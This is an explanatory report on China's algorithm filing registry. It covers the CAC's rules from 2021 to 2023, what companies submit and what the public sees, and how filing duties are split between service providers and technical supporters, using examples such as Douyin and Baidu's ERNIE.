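# China's algorithm filing registry and the division of oversight duties across the AI supply chain

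## The registry, its rules and the companies they bind

China's algorithm registry is a government database in which companies must record certain algorithms and artificial intelligence services they offer to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs it. The online system opened on 1 March 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Companies use it to submit documents and track their applications, and the public can use it to look up filing information.

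At first the registry mainly covered algorithms that rank search results, choose the next video in a feed or dispatch delivery riders, but most entries are now for generative AI. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese system with a British register of government algorithms and counted 5,822 Chinese entries from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. About 67 per cent were generative AI services, and another 20 per cent were technology that one firm supplies for another firm's service. Most organisations (76 per cent) had a single entry; Tencent had the most, with 33. An AI product often passes through several companies before it reaches a user, and the Chinese rules give those companies different duties.

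### Filing, the regulator and the rank of its rules

The Chinese word for filing is *beian* (备案), roughly "putting on record", and the practice is older than any rule on algorithms. Anyone who plans to run a non-commercial website must inform the state by filing with the provincial telecommunications administration, according to AppInChina's English text of the *Administrative Measures for the Filing of Non-Commercial Internet Information Services* (2024). Operators of commercial internet services must instead apply to the telecommunications authorities for permission and meet set conditions, including a business plan and sound security procedures, according to the English text of the rules held by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

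As written, the rules for filing an algorithm resemble those for a website owner's filing. According to *Translation* (2022), a version of the recommendation-algorithm provisions by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Article 24 gives a company ten working days after it starts a service to file. Article 25 requires the authorities to accept a complete set of papers within 30 working days and lists missing material as the only ground for refusal. Yet Pi and colleagues describe the system as pre-market approval. Other duties bring the system closer to that description. A 2018 rule requires many services to submit a security assessment before launch, app stores must check for filings, and regulators test generative AI services before accepting them. Together these requirements can keep a product off the market even though Article 24 alone would let it start.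 It is harder to establish how strictly officials examine the papers, since Pi and colleagues worked from published documents and could not observe the checks.

The CAC is both a party and a state body. Its website carries two names, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which belongs to the Communist Party, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which belongs to the government. The foreword to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the security assessment rules describes the CAC as the primary regulator for online content and dates its rise to a crackdown on social media in 2013. That background explains much about the registry. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the first two algorithm rules to official worry about what people see online, particularly on the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm weakened the party's control over which stories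 reached readers, and in a wave of face-swap videos. The CAC coordinates oversight and shares it with the telecommunications and police authorities, while provincial cyberspace offices take in applications.

The CAC's rules rank fairly low in Chinese law. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee outrank the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which in turn outrank the rules issued by ministries and commissions. The registry is based on rules of this third kind. China Justice Observer's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), for example, lists the provisions on synthetic media as a "departmental rule". Such rules still bind companies, but the penalties are modest. A company that fails to file under the recommendation-algorithm provisions risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and only if it refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious.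 To impose heavier penalties, the authorities must use a higher law.

### Four documents, 2021 to 2023

The registry entered official policy on 17 September 2021, when nine agencies, among them the CAC and the party's Central Propaganda Department, issued guiding opinions on the governance of algorithms. The opinions set a target of about three years for building a full system of supervision. Point nine, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), calls for an algorithm filing system and for officials to publish its results. The opinions did not require any company to file.

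The CAC published draft provisions on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. The final text took effect on 1 March 2022 and created a binding duty to file algorithms. It covers five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. Sheehan observes that the term "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in the text. But because the provisions already covered generative algorithms, later rules on AI could use the same filing system.

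The deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using AI to create or alter text, images, sound or video. According to Sheehan, technology companies steered officials towards this term and away from "deepfake". The provisions extended the duties along the supply chain by requiring technical supporters, the organisations that supply the technology behind another firm's synthetic-media service, to file too. Article 13 also requires app stores to check whether such services have completed their security assessments and filings (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022).

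Seven agencies then signed the interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. The final text came three months after the public draft, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note by 解 and 赵 (2023) from the law firm Han Kun. The measures added duties specific to services that generate content for the public. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), also counts a company as a provider if it supplies the service through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A model developer can therefore still count as a provider when a different firm designs the app.

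Article 17 of the interim measures requires a security assessment "according to relevant state provisions" and an algorithm filing under the earlier recommendation rules. It does not mention a separate filing for large models, but regulators run one, and the CAC cites the measures as its authority. Pi and colleagues describe a process of online submission, meetings with local offices and rounds of testing, and find no explicit legal basis for that combination. The measures do not set out the full procedure, so companies must learn part of it from officials.

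### The public-opinion test

All three binding rules require a provider to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capability" (the usual English translation), but none of them defines these terms.

The 2018 security assessment rules, quoted here in DigiChina's translation, come closest to a definition. The first part of Article 2 lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps, along with "corresponding functions" in other products. The second part covers any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite the public "to engage in specific activities". This second part has no clear limit, whereas the list is fairly concrete. Article 3 also lets local cyberspace or police authorities demand an assessment by written notice in circumstances that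 the rules do not specify.

It is unclear whether a photo-retouching app has "public opinion properties", since its users are not debating politics but can put words on a picture and share it. If the company files unnecessarily, it loses time and money. If it wrongly decides not to file, an app store may refuse the app or regulators may suspend it. Most firms would therefore file, so the vague wording widens the registry without any new rule. The CAC also didn't have to write a new trigger for chatbots in 2023, because the phrase it had used for forums and microblogs in 2018 could be read to cover them.

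In practice, according to Pi and colleagues, the duty reaches all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and APIs open to users, wherever the developer is based. Recent official wording mostly fits that reading. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on newly filed services, still uses the test to describe who goes through filing or registration. But its next sentence, which requires generative AI apps and functions already online to display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, doesn't mention the test. If the broad reading is right, the test no longer excludes many generative AI services, and the duty depends on whether a service is public-facing.

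### What stays outside the generative AI measures

Under Article 2, the interim measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank that gives its staff an internal writing assistant is therefore exempt, but it becomes a provider under the measures if it puts the same assistant in its customer app.

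段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain in *平衡与发展*, another Han Kun note, that the agencies narrowed the rules by adding the exemption after public comments on the draft. In their view, it greatly lightened the burden on firms still developing a model and reassured businesses that wanted the technology only for their own office work. The exemption has no limit on size or capability, so a laboratory may train a very powerful model and use it internally for months without having to file anything under these measures. The measures also do not cover a Chinese company that serves only users abroad. They do cover services that reach mainland users from abroad, and under Article 20 the CAC can have the relevant organisations take technical measures against those that break the rules.

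Articles 2 and 22 do not settle whether the rules cover a developer that sells only to other firms. Article 22 treats supply through an API as providing a service, but Article 2 requires that the service reach the public. Pi and colleagues describe the large-model filing as covering models made available to the public or to third-party developers, which suggests that regulators lean towards inclusion. The exemption does not extend to other laws, so data protection statutes, for instance, still apply to an internal tool.

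### One chatbot, four companies

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells API access to it. A smaller firm uses the API to build a homework chatbot for the public. An app store carries the chatbot, and a pupil posts a chatbot-generated picture to a short-video platform.

The smaller firm is the service provider, because it offers the chatbot to users. The developer is a technical supporter for that chatbot, and the API clause can also make it a provider. The app store has to check the chatbot's filing status. The short-video platform had no part in making the picture, but Article 9 of the recommendation-algorithm provisions requires it to label any unlabelled synthetic content it finds before that content can spread further.

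Three procedures apply along this chain:

- **Algorithm filing** (算法备案) enters an algorithm in the CAC's online system.
- **Large-model filing** (生成式人工智能服务备案) is a separate and stricter procedure for public generative AI services, and includes testing by regulators.
- **Local registration** (登记) is a lighter procedure at a provincial cyberspace office for products that directly call a model already on file.

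| Company | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Large-model filing, and algorithm filing as technical supporter | It supplies a generative model on which another firm's public service runs |
| Chatbot firm | Local registration, and algorithm filing as service provider | Its public product directly calls the developer's filed model |
| App store | None for the chatbot | It checks other companies' filings |
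| Short-video platform | Algorithm filing for its own video feed | The feed recommends content to the public; the pupil's picture brings only a labelling duty |

Most newcomers are now in the chatbot firm's position. By 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the large-model filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration. But over the preceding two months, new registrations outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133.

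## The recommendation-algorithm filings: what companies submit and what the public sees

In August 2022 the CAC published the registry's first thirty entries, and news organisations reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had shared closely guarded details with the state. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter issue from the same week, gave a less dramatic account based on the manual that companies follow when they file. That December, Sheehan and Du (2022) found in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that the published descriptions contained almost no meaningful detail. They also read the manual and concluded that companies give the CAC considerably more information than it publishes.

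### The first thirty entries

The CAC's list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), is a table giving each algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, the main use and a filing number. The CAC left the last column, for remarks, blank in all thirty rows. Seventeen of the algorithms personalise what users see. Four search or filter, four rank, three handle deliveries, and two generate or convert content.

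The law firm Linklaters, in *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, counted 24 companies behind the entries, with algorithms in 37 apps, 11 websites and four mini programs (which run inside a larger app). Given the public-opinion test, the firm had expected mostly news and other content services, but it also found job adverts, shopping, food delivery, a speech-to-text tool and the feed of a stock-market app. It wondered whether companies were eager to look compliant or provincial offices were interpreting the duty broadly. Either explanation would make the registry a poor guide to who strictly has to file.

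Linklaters counted each legal entity as a separate company. Feng, in *China's internet watchdog receives app algorithm information from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance*, attributed six entries to Alibaba, but the list names Taobao, Tmall and the logistics firm Cainiao separately. Every later count of the registry has the same problem.

Baidu's entries include a censorship algorithm that finds and handles illegal material in users' posts. It went through the same filing procedure as Taobao's shopping recommendations.

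### Douyin's entry, field by field

Row 17 is the entry for Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China. It lists the algorithm's name as the "Douyin personalised recommendation algorithm", its type as personalisation, its owner as Beijing ByteDance Technology, and its products as Douyin, Xigua Video and Toutiao. The product field is the most useful of these because it lists Toutiao, the news app whose feed had worried officials, under the same algorithm as the short-video app. According to the main-use field, the algorithm recommends posts, videos, goods and services based on a user's clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes.

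The entry therefore shows that one filed algorithm covers entertainment, news and shopping. Readers cannot tell from it whether the three apps run the same model or pool their users' data, or how the algorithm weighs a dislike against a minute of viewing.

The thirty filing numbers share a structure. In 110108823483902220017, the first six digits are an area code (here Beijing's Haidian district), and the next eight are the same across all of one company's entries. The next digit gives the type of algorithm (2 for personalisation), and the two after that give the year. Article 26 of the recommendation-algorithm provisions, in the DigiChina translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), requires companies to display the number prominently in the app and link to the published information.

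The link should lead to a longer text. Article 16 obliges companies to publicise the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their recommendation services "in a suitable manner". Douyin's version, which Pekingnology translated, adds device information, location and purchases to the signals in the CAC's list. The system estimates how likely the user is to interact with each video in a pool of candidates. It then sorts the candidates, spreads out similar ones and applies "intervention" before showing any to the user. To keep users out of an "information cocoon", each round of recommendations also includes some categories that the user has seldom watched and one random item.

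Douyin's description is a fair outline of how a modern feed works, and much of it would fit any of its rivals. It doesn't give the size of the share reserved for unfamiliar categories or explain what "intervention" means. Article 11 requires services to maintain a mechanism for manual intervention and to show content in line with "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, hot-search lists and other prominent places. Other companies are just as brief about intervention. According to the CAC's list, Tencent News ranks its top stories through "intervention strategies", and *爱奇艺算法备案情况公示*, a notice from the large video platform iQIYI, includes "manual rules" among the steps that adjust its recommendations. These disclosures confirm that people shape the feeds through rules, but they don't include the rules themselves.

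Sheehan and Du took their example from Weibo, a microblogging service whose hot-search list shows the most popular topics of the moment. In its public filing Weibo described the ranking roughly as follows:

*popularity = (searches + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate*

Sheehan and Du accept that the formula may be accurate, but point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it. The formula also has no term for the manual intervention that Article 11 requires in hot-search lists.

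The entry for Meituan, a food-delivery company, contains even less of the information that matters to the people affected. Its algorithm calculates when an order should arrive and matches the order with a rider. Dispatch algorithms had become a public issue in China because they created dangerous conditions for riders, and Article 20 requires services that use them to protect workers' pay and rest. A rider who looks up the entry will not learn how Meituan sets the delivery time or what happens after a late delivery.

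Some companies' own notices give more detail than the CAC's entries. The CAC's entry for Youku, a video site, mentions only users' "basic information" and history. Youku's *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, under the same filing number, specifies gender, age and region. It also discloses that Youku uses predicted preferences to push content and commercial messages to people in third-party apps.

Douyin later disclosed more about its algorithm outside the registry. On 30 March 2025 its president announced a website explaining the recommendation algorithm's principles and how it predicts what users will do, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). By then Douyin's filing had been public for more than two and a half years. TechNode linked the site to continuing concern about filter bubbles and bias, which suggests that the filing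 had done little to ease that concern.

### What the regulator receives

A company can enter an algorithm only after officials approve the company's own details, according to the Guangzhou government's guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The guide lists four main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the security self-assessment and the text intended for the public. The company enters the rest in online forms. The table combines descriptions of the user manual by Pekingnology and by Sheehan and Du with the fuller list of fields in the study by Pi and colleagues.

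| Submitted to the regulator | Published |
|---|---|
| Company's name, address and business licence; identity document of its legal representative | Company's name |
| Identity document and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm | Nothing |
| Algorithm's name, type, launch date, version and field of use | Name, type and field of use |
| Sources of training data; whether inputs include biometric or identity information | At most, general kinds of user data |
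| Model architecture and logic | Short account of principle and mechanism in plain language |
| Risks, preventive measures and the security self-assessment | Nothing specific |
| Product, functions and access paths; monthly active users; personalisation controls; protection of minors | Product's name and main use |

An access path is the route a user takes through an app to reach the algorithm, for example from the home screen to a particular feed. Officials can follow the path to find the function in the product themselves. From the paths and the monthly user numbers, they can see how many people an algorithm may reach and where.

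The two early readings of the manual differ on whether companies must disclose their training data. Sheehan and Du report that companies must name every open-source and self-built data set and state where the data came from. According to Pekingnology, this part of the form is optional. Pi and colleagues list data sources among the information companies submit but do not address whether the field is required. If Pekingnology is right, the CAC may have no record of the training data behind some of the country's largest feeds.

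Companies do not appear to hand over source code. Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that the filing gives the government direct access to the algorithms, as some commentators had assumed, and they cite later reporting that supports their reading. Article 29 requires officials to keep the commercial secrets they learn confidential, which helps explain why the public sees so little of what companies submit.

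Most of the evidence suggests that officials check whether an ordinary filing is complete but seldom test its substance. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes this filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a Chinese legal critique by Liu (2025), also describes the review as one of form, and Pi and colleagues classify it as a procedural check. Officials may also lack the technical skill for a deeper review. Sheehan and Du mention a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their work to CAC officials.

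A filing can still be useful later even if nobody examines it closely when it arrives. If a feed causes a scandal, officials already know who is responsible for the algorithm and what the company said about its risks. They can cancel a filing that the company obtained by submitting false material or hiding relevant facts, and in serious cases impose the same fine as for failing to file. This works only if the company's statements, especially those in its self-assessment, are specific enough to be proved false.

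### Seven templates for the self-assessment

In 2022 Sheehan and Du could only speculate about the contents of the security self-assessment, which companies upload as a file. Pi and colleagues later collected the CAC's seven templates. The provisions name five types of algorithm, but the CAC split search from filtering and gave generative AI separate templates for service providers and technical supporters.

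All seven templates require measures to reduce risk and protect users' rights. The table shows what else each one requires. The descriptions of the algorithms follow Pi and colleagues and Wang and Yang's definitions in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a law firm's guide to filing.

| Template | What the algorithm does | Further demands |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Chooses content from a user's attributes or behaviour | Content governance, diversity safeguards |
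| Information retrieval | Finds content that matches a search | Content governance, diversity safeguards |
| Ranking and selection | Sets the order of items | Content governance, diversity safeguards |
| Content filtering | Identifies and screens content by set conditions | Content governance |
| Scheduling and dispatch | Matches supply with demand or plans routes | Decision evaluation, model security |
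| Generative AI, technical supporter | Supplies generation to business clients | Model security, data security |
| Generative AI, service provider | Generates content for users | Content governance, model security, data security |

The "content governance" section covers the company's control over what its service spreads. It does not appear in filings for dispatch algorithms, which assign work, or in filings by technical supporters, whose clients deal with the public. Only filings for dispatch algorithms must include an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions. That evaluation could be the most valuable part of the filing for Meituan's riders, but the regulator does not publish it.

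Douyin's public text probably discusses information cocoons because the company already had to address the subject for the regulator to meet the demand for diversity safeguards. It is odder that the template for personalised feeds omits data security, because these feeds depend on detailed records of people's behaviour. The CAC may think that user rights and the separate law on personal information cover it sufficiently.

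The CAC gives each type of algorithm its own template, which makes it harder for a company to submit the same general assurances for a search engine and a delivery system. The template determines which subjects a report covers, but not how well it covers them. Liu objects that the form is still generic because it does not demand more of a high-risk algorithm than of a harmless one of the same type. Outsiders also cannot compare two companies' answers, because the CAC does not publish the completed reports.

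### Keeping an entry up to date

A company must report any change in the filed information within ten working days, the same limit as for a first filing. When it ends the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing. If it does not, the authorities are to cancel it.

Companies must report changes to the information they filed, a rule that suits recommendation algorithms badly. In its public text, ByteDance describes a model that adjusts continuously to what users do. A filing contains no model weights, so the company apparently has nothing to report as long as the description still fits, no matter how much the feed's behaviour has changed. The form includes a version number, so a formal new release could require a report. The provisions do not define how large a change to the algorithm must be before a company has to report it.

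### The value of the published entries

Liu says the entries are thin partly because the provisions do not specify which details a company must publish. Companies largely decide for themselves, and they have good reason to protect what they regard as trade secrets. Liu thinks this discourages people from taking part in oversight, because they cannot tell whether an algorithm affects their interests. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with model cards, the short documents that some developers publish with a model. Model cards usually report how well a model performs, often for different groups of people, while China's registry concentrates on security and the state keeps the evaluation of bias to itself.

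The lists are also awkward to use. The CAC releases them in batches as Word documents, and Pi and colleagues found no online tool for searching, filtering or systematically exploring them. Liu, however, writes that the public can query entries on the registry's website. Both accounts can be right if visitors can look up an algorithm they already know of but can't explore the whole collection.

Defenders of the entries accept most of this but point to how many there are. Pi and colleagues argue that poor individual records can still reveal a great deal about an industry in aggregate. They read 17 Chinese rules, templates and guides to find out what companies submit, and analysed the published lists to see who had filed what. Of the 5,822 entries they counted, only about 740, roughly one in eight, are for the feeds, searches, rankings, filters and dispatch systems that the registry was built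 for; the rest are for generative AI. Wang and Yang report that the CAC had published 448 entries on its list for such algorithms by August 2024, so that part of the registry is still growing, but slowly.

Pi and colleagues also conclude that repeat filings cluster among a few technology leaders, but their figures support this only weakly. The top five (Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing) together hold 105 entries, less than 2 per cent of the total. About 900 entities have more than one entry, and together they account for roughly half the registry.

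In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China combined the lists for synthetic media and generative AI services, which together had 3,739 entries in April 2025, and added each owner's sector, parent group and links to the state. Five places (Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu) accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the entries. Organisations with state ties held about 22 per cent, and foreign companies 0.5 per cent. Apart from general-purpose and multimedia tools, education and health had the most entries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used the same two kinds of list to argue that private companies, not the state, drive the industry's development. Neither analysis required companies to answer a survey, and outsiders would struggle to assemble a comparable picture of most other countries.

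These figures have flaws, several of which Schaefer points out. A language model assigned the sectors, and Schaefer checked a sample of 500. Some entries are probably duplicates. Company rankings depend on how one counts subsidiaries. Alibaba ranks first in Schaefer's count, with 66 entries, but is not in the top five in Pi and colleagues' count, which Tencent leads with 33. Schaefer also assumes that every registered tool is in operation, which is true only if companies or officials cancel the entries for tools no longer in use.

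Local subsidies may also distort the counts. Shenzhen has offered up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, and Wang and Yang cite a district of Guangzhou that pays up to 200,000 yuan. These subsidies give companies a reason to file minor tools that similar companies elsewhere would leave out. Part of Guangdong's large share may therefore reflect the subsidies, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

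Taken together, the filings are useful to investors, researchers and officials, who want to know what algorithms exist and where. Sheehan and Du see a similar benefit for the CAC, which in 2022 had little idea of what it did not know and can use the filings to decide what to ask for next. It is uncertain how much the state benefits in practice. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a Chinese article on generative AI filings, lists shortcomings in how authorities handle filings and proposes a system for sharing the information between departments.

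Users cannot tell from the aggregate figures how an algorithm affects them. That ByteDance holds 23 entries does not help a Douyin user understand why a video appeared, and a Meituan rider cannot learn how the company sets a deadline from 740 entries on feeds and dispatch systems. The CAC could tell the public more without exposing trade secrets, for example by publishing summaries of the self-assessments.

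Even analysts have trouble telling which entries matter. DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the model that made it famous. Anyone could have found its name there, but by April 2025 Schaefer had counted 971 entries that companies described as "large models", and the published fields contain no measure of capability.

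## Baidu's ERNIE, filed twice: the service provider and the technical supporter

One AI model can have two entries in the registry, so the number of entries is not the number of models in China. Bit Wise reports that Baidu has filed its language model ERNIE twice, once as service provider for its consumer app and website, and once as technical supporter for its business products. Baidu has many more duties as a provider than as a supporter, even though the model is the same.

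The two filings match two ways of selling the model. Baidu opened its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, to the general public on 31 August 2023, DW reported. Five days later the company presented an update of Qianfan, its large language model platform for businesses. *Baidu expands AI across multiple industries* (Fan, 2023) reports that Qianfan covered more than 400 uses in fields such as finance, energy and government affairs.

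Baidu deals directly with the people who use its chatbot, but another company often serves the people who use products built on its business offering. For example, a travel company might offer the public a trip-planning assistant that runs on Baidu's ERNIE model.

A company that is both service provider and technical supporter for the same algorithm must file separately in each role, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a filing guide from the law firm Zhong Lun (AIGC is short for AI-generated content). A company that buys the technology must also file as a provider, whether or not its supplier has filed. The travel company and every other client that puts ERNIE into a public product therefore need their own entries. If several subsidiaries of a corporate group share an algorithm, the group can have the one that controls it do the filing, although the group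 may have to explain the arrangement if another subsidiary holds the website filing for the product.

The forms differ mainly in the last step, where a provider describes its product and what it does, while a supporter describes how it supplies its technology to clients. The Guangzhou government's guide contains the same choice. An official can open Baidu's app and look for the function listed in the consumer entry. For the business entry, the public sees a client's screen, which the client has to file separately.

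Zhong Lun also warns that a filing can take more than two months, longer than the official 30 working days, because companies often have to revise and resubmit their documents. This suggests that officials read the filings more closely than the word "formality" implies, though the revisions may only concern missing details.

Pi and colleagues counted 19 entries for Baidu in November 2025. Because ERNIE was filed twice, those entries may well cover fewer than 19 distinct models.

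### The list of June 2023

The CAC published its first list of deep synthesis filings on 20 June 2023, about five months after the provisions took effect. *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms* (Zhang, 2023) reports that the list had two groups of algorithms, those of providers and those of technical supporters. The providers' algorithms were mainly for apps aimed at individuals, and included Baidu's text-to-image tool and a video generator from the short-video company Kuaishou. The supporters mostly served businesses, and their algorithms included a make-up effect from ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, and a face-synthesis algorithm from Tencent Cloud.

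The speech technology company iFlytek appeared in both groups, as provider of a voice recognition algorithm and as technical supporter for Spark, its large language model. A language model can therefore belong to either group, depending on how a company offers it. iFlytek had filed Spark as a model for other businesses to build on.

The division was easy to miss. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) called all 41 entries "providers". Its examples included Meituan's customer-service algorithm and Baidu's PLATO, an earlier large model.

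The second list came out on 1 September, the day after ERNIE Bot opened to the public. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* treats it as authorisation for companies to offer chatbots. Later batches were much larger. Feng (2024), in *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, reports that one batch included algorithms from foreign firms such as HP. The registry has kept the two roles throughout, and percentages in the study by Pi and colleagues imply roughly 3,900 provider entries and 1,160 supporter entries by November 2025. This ratio of more than three to one would be expected if many public products run on a smaller number of supplied models, though the published lists do not link products to their suppliers.

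### Who has which duties

Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022, English version) defines both roles. A service provider is an organisation or individual that provides deep synthesis services, and a technical supporter is one that provides "technical support for deep synthesis services". The article also defines users, who make, copy, publish or spread information with such a service.

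These legal definitions do not depend on whether the customer is a person or a company, although the common shorthand that providers serve consumers and technical supporters serve businesses is right in most cases. Article 9 lets users prove their identity with a unified social credit code, the number that identifies a Chinese organisation, so a provider's users can include businesses. If an advertising agency buys an avatar tool to make its own clips, the agency fits the definition of a user and the seller fits that of a provider. If the agency builds the same tool into an app for the public, the agency becomes the provider and the seller becomes its technical supporter.

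The definition of a technical supporter is also short, and does not mention a contract, payment or an API. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download might therefore count as the technical supporter of every service that uses it, or of none, since it may not know those services exist.

The table follows the official Chinese text of the provisions. It leaves out Article 13, which concerns app stores, and Article 18, which forbids removing or tampering with the labels.

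| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Run management systems for user registration, algorithm review, ethics review, data security, fraud prevention and emergencies | Provider |
| 8 | Publish rules for the service; remind users and technical supporters of their information security duties | Provider |
| 9 | Verify users' real identity; withhold publishing functions from unverified users | Provider |
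| 10 | Review users' inputs and the outputs; keep logs; act on illegal or harmful material and report it | Provider |
| 11 | Refute false information that people make or spread with the service, and report it | Provider |
| 12 | Offer channels for appeals and complaints, with published time limits | Provider |
| 14 | Manage and protect training data; where a tool edits faces or voices, prompt users to inform the person concerned and obtain separate consent | Both |
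| 15 | Regularly review, assess and verify the algorithms; carry out security assessments of certain sensitive tools | Both |
| 16 | Add technical marks to outputs without impairing use; keep logs | Provider |
| 17 | Label outputs conspicuously where they could mislead the public | Provider |
| 19 | File the algorithm; display the filing number and a link to the published information | Both |
| 20 | Carry out a security assessment for new products or functions that meet the public-opinion test | Provider |
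| 21 | Cooperate with inspections; suspend services and remove risks when the authorities order it | Both |

Of the ten articles the table lists from 7 to 17, eight bind only the provider and two bind both the provider and the technical supporter. None binds the supporter alone, so a company that becomes a supporter instead of a provider has fewer duties and no new ones.

Several of the duties are narrower than a short label suggests. Article 14 requires the company to prompt the user to obtain consent from the person whose face or voice is edited, but not to obtain that consent itself. A supporter such as Tencent Cloud depends on its client even to show the prompt, because it has to appear in an app that the client controls.

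Article 15 requires a security assessment of models, templates and other tools that generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information. It also covers tools for special objects or scenes that may involve national security, the national image or the public interest. Companies can do the assessment themselves or hire a specialist body. Tencent Cloud's face-synthesis algorithm is an obvious candidate, and the company could not avoid the assessment by selling it only to other businesses.

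Under Article 8, the travel company must conspicuously remind Baidu of Baidu's information security duties. The provisions do not require Baidu to instruct the travel company in return, even though Baidu knows far more about the model.

The filing duty in Article 19 is less certain for supporters than the table shows. A provider must file if its service meets the public-opinion test. The article's next paragraph requires supporters to file "by reference to" that rule (参照) but does not repeat the test. This could mean that Baidu must file only if a client's service meets the test, or that every technical supporter must file. Baidu can hardly know what future clients will build, so filing is the safer choice, as it is for providers unsure whether their service meets the test.

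### Who reviews the output

Suppose a customer asks the travel company's assistant about a border region, and ERNIE writes a reply that breaks Chinese content rules. The travel company must review the question and the answer, keep the log, deal with the reply and report it. The provisions do not require Baidu, as technical supporter, to check the reply. If the customer asks Baidu's own chatbot the same question, Baidu must do all of this itself.

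The security self-assessment templates follow the same division. Pi and colleagues found that the two templates for generative AI differ only in content governance, which the provider alone must cover. A supporter can therefore report how well it protects a model against attack without reporting what its clients' users see.

Zhong Lun's account differs on one point, because it lists user rights among the subjects that only providers add, along with content governance, marking of generated content and the refutation of rumours. Pi and colleagues compared the templates themselves, so their version is safer to rely on, but Zhong Lun's list fits the provisions closely, since Article 12's requirement for complaint channels applies only to providers. Perhaps the supporter's section on user rights covers narrower matters, such as the consent prompt for editing faces and voices. The CAC may also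 have revised the template after Zhong Lun wrote its guide.

It is practical to make the provider responsible for output because the provider has verified its users' identities, sees the whole conversation and can close an account. A supplier with hundreds of clients may see only a stream of requests, without knowing who sent them or what the product is for. The arrangement is also familiar to the CAC. Bit Wise describes continuing contact between the regulator and AI companies after launch and compares it to how officials deal with online content platforms.

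This division of duties is weak because the provider has the least power over the model. The travel company can block a reply or add words to a filter, but it cannot retrain ERNIE. If the same fault affects a hundred clients' products, each client has to catch it separately. Article 10 requires the travel company to report illegal material to the authorities, but no article requires it to tell Baidu, which could correct the fault for all its clients.

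Two articles partly fill this gap. Article 15 requires the supporter to review its algorithms regularly. Article 21 allows the authorities to order it to suspend services and remove a hazard, but only after they find a fairly large information security risk. Smaller faults, or faults that nobody reports, can stay in the model.

Providers have the opposite problem, because Articles 14 and 15 also apply to them. The travel company must strengthen its management of training data and verify how the algorithm works, even if it has never had access to either. Zhong Lun's guide lists the algorithm's workflow, data and model among the subjects of the self-assessment. The travel company will need to get much of this information from Baidu, but the deep synthesis provisions give it no right to demand it. This is a rather poor division of responsibility for the model, although the provisions divide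 responsibility for content quite clearly.

### One role in the 2023 measures

The interim measures on generative AI, which took effect seven months after the deep synthesis provisions, do not mention technical supporters. They define only providers and users, and the API clause in Article 22 can make a model's developer a provider as well. Baidu's position therefore depends on which rule one applies.

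| Service | Deep synthesis provisions | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot, run by Baidu | Baidu is the provider | Baidu is the provider |
| ERNIE, supplied to the travel company through an API | Baidu is the technical supporter | Baidu may be a provider |
| The travel company's assistant | The travel company is the provider | The travel company is the provider |

The second row matters because Article 9 makes providers responsible for the model's output as producers of online information content. If both companies are providers, both have that responsibility for the same reply. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it. Baidu would have none of these duties if it were only a technical supporter.

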